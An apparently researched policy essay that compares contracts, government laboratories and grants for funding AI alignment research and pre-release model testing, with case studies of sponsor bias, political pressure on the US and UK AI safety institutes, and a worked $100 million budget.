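Sponsors rarely need to falsify anything to get this result. The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were about as well conducted as the others by most standard measures. A company can choose a weak rival treatment, give the rival drug at an unhelpful dose, emphasise the most flattering outcome or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. The FDA had records of 74 trials and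 considered 38 of them positive. Companies published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive and only 3 were published as disappointing. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51 percent positive.

A developer sponsoring an AI evaluation has similar choices. It can compare its model with a weak rival, give the model too little computing power to show a dangerous ability, or publish only the tests the model passes. The drug studies are therefore a good guide to what would happen if developers paid for tests of their own models, but a poorer guide to the effects of company funding for alignment theory, where grant holders usually aren't testing the sponsor's product.

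### When a discipline reviews itself

A discipline can capture a programme without anyone behaving dishonestly. Reviewers fund the problems they find important, the winners train students in the same methods, and some of those students become the next reviewers. Reviewers' caution about new ideas makes this worse. NSF's AI safety competition showed a mild drift towards established fields, though its call for proposals probably contributed more to this than its reviewers did.

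A neighbouring field could capture alignment research, and so could one of its own schools of thought. Researchers who study the inner workings of models may find theory too remote from real systems, while theorists may think they can learn little from those experiments about more capable models. A panel made up mostly of either group would have a reasonable argument for each decision and still leave the country with only one kind of research.

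In-house laboratories and programme managers are also at risk of capture, because the same few people choose the work year after year. But a minister can replace a programme manager whose taste has become too narrow. Changing a whole field's idea of good work is much harder, because the government has to ask people in that field who the experts are.

### Political control of the American centre

CAISI's repeated changes of director leave it open to political pressure. When Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but had not done so by November.

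A director who is temporary, or who has just seen a predecessor dismissed, is in a weak position to defend an unwelcome finding. The centre's reporting line adds to the problem. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told ABC News that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal instructions are hard to trace, because a telephone call asking someone to soften a conclusion may leave no record.

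Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that it has altered any, but because the centre has stopped publishing its reports, outsiders would have little chance of noticing if it did.

Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Vannevar Bush's access to Roosevelt did protect OSRD, but Bush also had a formal post, a large budget and an established reputation. CAISSI has only an acting director and a small budget. Its next budgets will show whether closeness brings more money, but a loss of independence might not become apparent until the centre failed to warn about a dangerous model.

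### How Britain lost access to new models

UK AISI's reliance on voluntary access left it exposed in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this was the policy for every new leading model "because they're American companies".

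Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between the two news reports, but the institute had probably been without at least one model for longer.

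The stated security reason is plausible. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous until somebody fixes those flaws, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But the US government could have tested the models at the same time as the British, as the two countries' institutes had done before. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

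Nobody has suggested that the institute changed a finding to regain access. Pressure would more likely influence its decisions in advance about what to test and how bluntly to describe the results. The institute's leaders now know that they can lose their most important work because of a decision in Washington, and that a company dependent on the US government's goodwill may comply with a request even when it isn't an order.

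### Company money in public programmes

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project raises a different concern, that a developer could influence which projects are funded. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money does not affect project selection. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and the new money let the programme fund more of them. A nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the grant, and OpenAI says it wants independent researchers to explore ideas that may not fit any one developer's plans.

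OpenAI is more likely to have influence in a later round, because officials who hope for another contribution might avoid topics that would embarrass the company, such as whether its own safety methods work. The institute that runs the fund also tests OpenAI's models, but the gift is about 8 percent of the institute's annual budget and pays for outside research rather than the testers' salaries, so the direct pressure is small. It would be smaller still if a separate body, such as a research council, received the money.

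The planned AI Biosecurity Lab would depend on companies much more. OpenAI and Anthropic could supply two-thirds of its resources if their contributions are counted at face value, based on figures in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). None of their contribution is cash, so the lab couldn't spend it on a rival's model or on more biologists.

This is a sensible way to get expensive tools for detecting biological threats. But scientists who build their software around two companies' models will find it hard to switch, and the same government has to judge whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. So the lab should have no part in that judgement. Its staff should also be free to publish cases where the donated models performed badly.

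### Which safeguards work?

A fixed term protects a director who gives unwelcome advice only if the person who dislikes the advice can't end the term early. Members of the US National Science Board had six-year terms, and the Trump administration still dismissed all of them in 2026. A term for CAISSI's director would need a law that limits the reasons for dismissal, and American courts may not accept such a limit. Terms can also be too short. A tester appointed for two years may already be thinking about a next job at one of the companies under test, so a short term should come with a waiting period before the tester can join one.

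A right to publish is easier to provide and enforce. A contract or grant can let the sponsor request a delay to protect specific secrets, but not stop publication. Giving researchers some money for their own questions also helps. When the University of Rochester took over the Navy's main analysis center in 1967, it insisted that 23 percent of the budget go to research the center proposed, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The new contract also provided for wider distribution of the center's studies. The Navy agreed because it wanted a university to run the center, and a government would have similar reasons to accept such terms from a good AI testing group.

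A government would have to pass a law requiring an in-house laboratory to publish its results. The drug trials suggest that the law should also require the laboratory to list each test publicly when the test begins, so that people can notice if a result is missing.

A research center with several funders can more easily survive angering one of them. RAND found other clients during the 1960s. In 1963 perhaps 900 of its 1,100 employees worked for the Air Force, but ten years later only about 400 of 1,000 did. The Air Force resented this and complained that RAND was no longer its confidential adviser. This mattered because a sponsor shares less with a center that also works for its rivals. For this protection to work, the funders must also want different things. Money from five AI companies protects a researcher from any one of them, but all five might prefer not to hear that their models need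 a much longer safety test.

Britain would need new legislation to give UK AISI a right of access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Such a law would protect the institute from a company's refusal, as the EU's law is meant to do for the AI Office. But it might not have helped in September, because Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and a law that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. If the law did apply, the company would have to choose between a British legal duty and an American request. It would have a stronger reason to resist the request, but Britain is a smaller market than the EU and might lose the model altogether. An agreement between the British and American governments could solve this problem better than a law aimed at companies.

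The best evidence supports a rule that no company chooses its tester. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a similar rule in an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For one group of factories, officials assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

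The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people. But the basic conflict of interest is the same, because an auditor who depends on the audited company for next year's work has a reason to report favourable results.

Governments could copy most of the scheme without a new laboratory. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and officials would assign each new model to a qualified tester, or to two testers when checking for the most dangerous abilities. There are too few testers for a true lottery, and some tests need a particular group's clearances or equipment. Repeating part of a test is easier. UK AISI could rerun a sample of a private tester's questions on the same model with the same computing budget, and a private group with access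 could rerun a sample of UK AISI's.

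## Which kind of alignment work suits which arrangement?

OSRD did not need a rule about who chooses the tester, because the Army and Navy tested its devices themselves and had strong reason to reject bad ones. Alignment research has no such customer, so a government should check which of the conditions that made a wartime arrangement work still hold before copying it.

### How far does the wartime record carry over?

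The military could order its units to use OSRD's results, but in most countries nothing obliges AI companies to act on alignment findings. In September 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others told Senate leaders that companies' new commitments to transparency were "ultimately only voluntary". Arrangements that involve the developer from the start, such as a joint research agreement or pre-release tests by a government laboratory, therefore have an advantage over grants, under which a university team may finish a useful method that no developer ever tries.

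The problem is worse in some other fields. Gross and Sampat discuss a well-known objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model for climate research. The project had one government customer, whereas clean energy has to suit countless users, many of whom have already paid for older equipment. In AI, by contrast, only a handful of companies build the leading models, so an official could meet all their safety teams within a week. A law setting safety standards would also give a regulator a reason to want the results, much as the war did for the Navy.

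In 1940 most of the experts Vannevar Bush needed worked outside government. The same is true in AI, but many of today's experts work for the companies whose models need testing. OSRD could sensibly pay Western Electric for radar research, while a government learns much less by paying an AI company to evaluate its own product. A national laboratory or an independent testing firm is therefore better suited to evaluation. Grants suit theory, because most of the relevant mathematicians and economists are at universities. Gross and Sampat count nearly 300 active research universities in the United States today, compared with the dozens that could do OSRD's work.

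Officials could also see whether a radar set detected an aircraft, so they knew when to let a contract lapse. Contracts and programme managers therefore suit alignment work that has a clear test. Where nobody agrees on what counts as success, many grants chosen by people who disagree with one another are safer, because a single official could be wrong for years before anyone noticed.

Despite these differences, OSRD's wartime principle for organising research still applies. It put work in one place when the parts depended on one another, as in radar, and spread it out when researchers could divide it, as in the search for malaria drugs. Gross and Sampat also argue that a crisis needs one body to oversee the whole portfolio, which the Covid response lacked. But close coordination takes managers' time and can do harm when projects are largely unrelated.

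### Matching the work to the arrangement

Tests that need classified knowledge belong in the national laboratories, which already have cleared staff and secure rooms. The best argument against this is that weapons designers are not experts at drawing out a model's full abilities. They could ask good questions, get poor answers and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. AI specialists on loan from a testing institute should therefore work alongside them. Getting security clearances for a few AI specialists is much easier than building up knowledge of weapon design elsewhere.

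An in-house laboratory suits tests of unreleased models, because it has a standing team and can protect companies' secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that, because there are roughly five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The main objection is that a government laboratory is open to political interference, since one instruction reportedly stopped the American centre's public reports. An outside group should therefore repeat some of the tests under a contract that lets it publish. The laboratory also needs enough staff to finish its tests on time, because under the framework the institute examined, a developer could release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline.

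Many groups can experiment on models that are available to rent or download, so grants should pay for most of this work. Several teams can then check one another's results and publish without needing permission. But the model an applicant wanted to study may be replaced before a grant competition ends. Short contracts with groups that already have staff and computing power are better when officials need an answer within weeks, for example about whether people can remove the safeguards from a popular open model.

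Long grants suit theory best, but Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving helped to start, is a serious counterexample because it is bringing several kinds of theory together in one organisation. If that works, alignment theory has more in common with radar than with malaria drugs, and 60 separate awards are a poor way to fund it. Nobody knows yet whether it will work, so a government could hedge by making one or two awards large enough to support a whole research group, alongside many small ones.

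Shared testing tools suit an in-house laboratory, though its staff may fall behind new kinds of system, as NACA did with jets. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened an isolated testbed that gives models data they have not seen before, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). It begins with image analysis, which is very different from testing for sabotage or deception. Outside users offer some protection against falling behind, because a laboratory will notice if companies and nonprofits stop using its software, but small contracts for rival tools would offer more.

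### Should the testers also award the grants?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should not become a research funder. They want it to concentrate on work that no other body can do as well, since its technical staff are its most important asset. It would help British testing firms grow, and would plan research with ARIA on subjects such as how to verify what AI systems are doing. The institute already funds research and has 60 alignment projects to supervise. The objection still has force, because working on applications takes alignment researchers away from research, and the team that ran the fund has lost several people.

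There is also a risk of capture. A professor who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish a criticism of the institute's tests.

The case for keeping both jobs in one body is that the institute's researchers can tell alignment work from work that merely uses the word. They know which questions come up in tests of new models, and they can give grant holders computing power and advice. A research council with no alignment staff would have to get that knowledge elsewhere, probably from the same people. OSRD's sections chose contractors and also followed their work, which helped them notice gaps.

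Splitting the work between the institute and a research council would keep most of these benefits. The institute could write the call and judge whether each proposal is relevant, while the council judges its quality, makes the award and handles the payments. This would add some delay, since the two organisations would have to agree. The delay is acceptable for theory, but not for a grant to answer an urgent question about a new model.

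### A worked example with $100 million a year

Suppose a government has $100 million a year for all five kinds of work. That is somewhat more than UK AISI's current budget and ten times CAISSI's. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives would authorise the same sum for the American centre in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

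All the scores, weights and allocations in this example are illustrative. Each arrangement gets a score from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) for speed, secrecy, talent and resistance to capture, in that order. The secrecy score covers protecting secrets and getting findings to the people who need them, so grants do well when there are no secrets to protect. "Laboratory" means a national laboratory for classified tests and an in-house laboratory for everything else. The number after the equals sign is the equally weighted average of the four scores.

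| Work | Contract | Laboratory | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | 3, 3, 3, 3 = 3.00 | 4, 5, 4, 2 = 3.75 | 1, 1, 1, 4 = 1.75 |
| Pre-release tests | 4, 3, 4, 2 = 3.25 | 5, 4, 3, 2 = 3.50 | 1, 1, 2, 4 = 2.00 |
| Experiments on available models | 4, 3, 4, 2 = 3.25 | 4, 3, 3, 2 = 3.00 | 2, 5, 3, 4 = 3.50 |
| Theory | 3, 3, 2, 2 = 2.50 | 3, 3, 3, 2 = 2.75 | 2, 5, 4, 3 = 3.50 |
| Shared tools | 4, 3, 4, 2 = 3.25 | 4, 4, 4, 3 = 3.75 | 2, 4, 2, 3 = 2.75 |

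In pre-release testing, for example, the laboratory scores 5 for speed because its team is already in place, 3 for talent because it pays civil service salaries, and 2 for capture because a minister can silence it. In theoretical work, grants score only 3 for capture because a small field reviews its own proposals.

No formula can determine how much each kind of work should get, so the government then decides: $15 million for classified tests, $25 million for pre-release tests, $25 million for experiments, $20 million for theory and $15 million for tools. Within each kind of work, the best arrangement gets all the money if it leads by at least half a point. If the lead is smaller, it gets 60 percent and the runner-up gets 40 percent. Changing one score by one point moves an average by a quarter of a point, so a quarter-point lead is too weak to justify giving all the money to one arrangement.

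Laboratories end up with $45 million, grants with $35 million and contracts with $20 million. The grant money is about as much as the Alignment Project has raised in total, but the government would spend it every year. At the project's average award, the grant money would pay for nearly 60 new projects a year. Finding enough good reviewers would probably be harder than finding applicants.

### What if decisive progress is two years away, or twenty?

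A government that expects decisive AI progress within two years should care more about speed, so its weights are 40 percent for speed, 25 percent each for secrecy and talent, and 10 percent for capture. A government that expects it in twenty years can wait for results but has to live with its institutions for longer, so its weights are 10 percent for speed, 20 percent for secrecy, and 35 percent each for talent and capture. The two governments also divide the money differently among the kinds of work, but the scores and the half-point rule stay the same.

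| Work | No firm forecast ($ million) | Two years ($ million) | Twenty years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | Laboratory 15 | Laboratory 20 | Laboratory 10 |
| Pre-release tests | Laboratory 15, contract 10 | Laboratory 21, contract 14 | Contract 9, laboratory 6 |
| Experiments on available models | Grant 15, contract 10 | Contract 18, laboratory 12 | Grant 25 |
| Theory | Grant 20 | Grant 3, laboratory 2 | Grant 35 |
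| Shared tools | Laboratory 15 | Laboratory 6, contract 4 | Laboratory 15 |
| Total | Laboratory 45, grant 35, contract 20 | Laboratory 61, contract 36, grant 3 | Grant 60, laboratory 31, contract 9 |

Laboratories remain the first choice for classified tests and tools in all three versions, and grants remain the first choice for theory. The forecast affects theory's funding, which ranges from $5 million to $35 million, much more than it affects who should do the work.

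The ranking changes most clearly for experiments on available models. With the two-year weights, contracts score 0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.10 × 2 = 3.55, and grants score 0.40 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 3.20, so grants fall from first place to last, just behind laboratories. For pre-release tests, contracts overtake laboratories in the twenty-year version, but the scores of 3.10 and 3.05 are effectively a tie.

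Every first choice in the two-year version stays the same if the weight on capture rises to 20 percent, with five points each taken from secrecy and talent. Someone who expects progress within two years could argue for giving capture more weight, because there would be no time to recover from a suppressed warning.

Following the two-year result would leave only $3 million for grants, which is too extreme given that the forecast could easily be wrong. Students would leave the field, and some would not return when funding was restored. Laboratories would also struggle to spend so much extra money quickly, because they would have to hire from the same small group of people. Keeping at least $15 million for grants would take 12 percent of this government's budget, a small amount for protection against these risks.

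Planning for twenty years and having only two would be a worse mistake, because the government would have only $6 million of in-house pre-release testing when it needed it most. Britain took more than a year after announcing its taskforce to publish test results. A government that is unsure how long it has should therefore build its testing team early and let its grant programme grow as more people learn the subject.

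### How do current proposals compare?

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it stronger than the other two main bills. The draft resembles the two-year budget, since government staff would do the testing as close to the models as possible. It would also give alignment research the customer it lacks, because models would have to meet government safety standards and the commerce secretary could block dangerous ones.

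The act's timing does not fit the two-year forecast, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months, three-quarters of the time such a government thinks it has. The power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but officials would have to use it without the evaluators meant to inform them. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still asking experts for comments when they published their outline in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

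*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes placing examiners inside the companies, and compares them with the Pentagon staff who oversee work in weapons factories. The national laboratories would help define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, which is a sensible use of their knowledge. But an examiner who spends years in one company may start to see its problems the way its managers do, so governments should rotate examiners between companies.

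The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. These could pay more than the civil service, and a president would find it harder to silence them. How well they work depends heavily on who chooses them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If each developer can pick its own, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as the Indian pollution auditors whom factories used to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators instead. Such a body could distribute the contract money in the worked budget, along with fees from the companies.

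The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a dedicated laboratory, set up as a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. The laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry while staying independent of commercial interests. In the worked example, better pay might raise the laboratory's talent score for pre-release tests from 3 to 4. Its average would then be 3.75, enough to receive all the funding for those tests under the half-point rule. But a new centre would need time to hire and to earn companies' trust, and losing one point for speed would cancel the gain. It would also depend on the Commerce Department, as RAND once depended on the Air Force, so an outside group should still repeat some of its tests.

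IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would expand the existing centre instead. It recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and a small, highly secure computing cluster, with access to Energy and Defense Department facilities for secret work. Expanding the centre would be quicker than starting an FFRDC if its leadership were stable, but it currently has only an acting director. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the centre harder to close but would not by itself let the director publish an unwelcome result.

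Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Under their 2025 bill, a developer could not put an advanced system on the market until the system met the safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department is well suited to nuclear tests but has no obvious advantage in tests for deception. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* but criticises it for not requiring companies to disclose models before training or internal use. Government testers might therefore learn of a dangerous model only after its developer had used it for months.

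The most radical option is to develop the most powerful AI in a single government project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should do this, but describes how to make it safer. Each approach to alignment would have its own team, because nobody knows which will work. Teams could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or stop important steps, such as training a new model.

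A single project would solve the adoption problem, since its leaders could order their engineers to use a better training method. Los Alamos shows how quickly one site can change direction. But the people judging the safety research would also be responsible for finishing the system, and everyone with access to the system would work for the project. Separate alignment teams would only partly fix this, because they would share a budget and a director. A separate laboratory, as Livermore was for Los Alamos, would be a better check.
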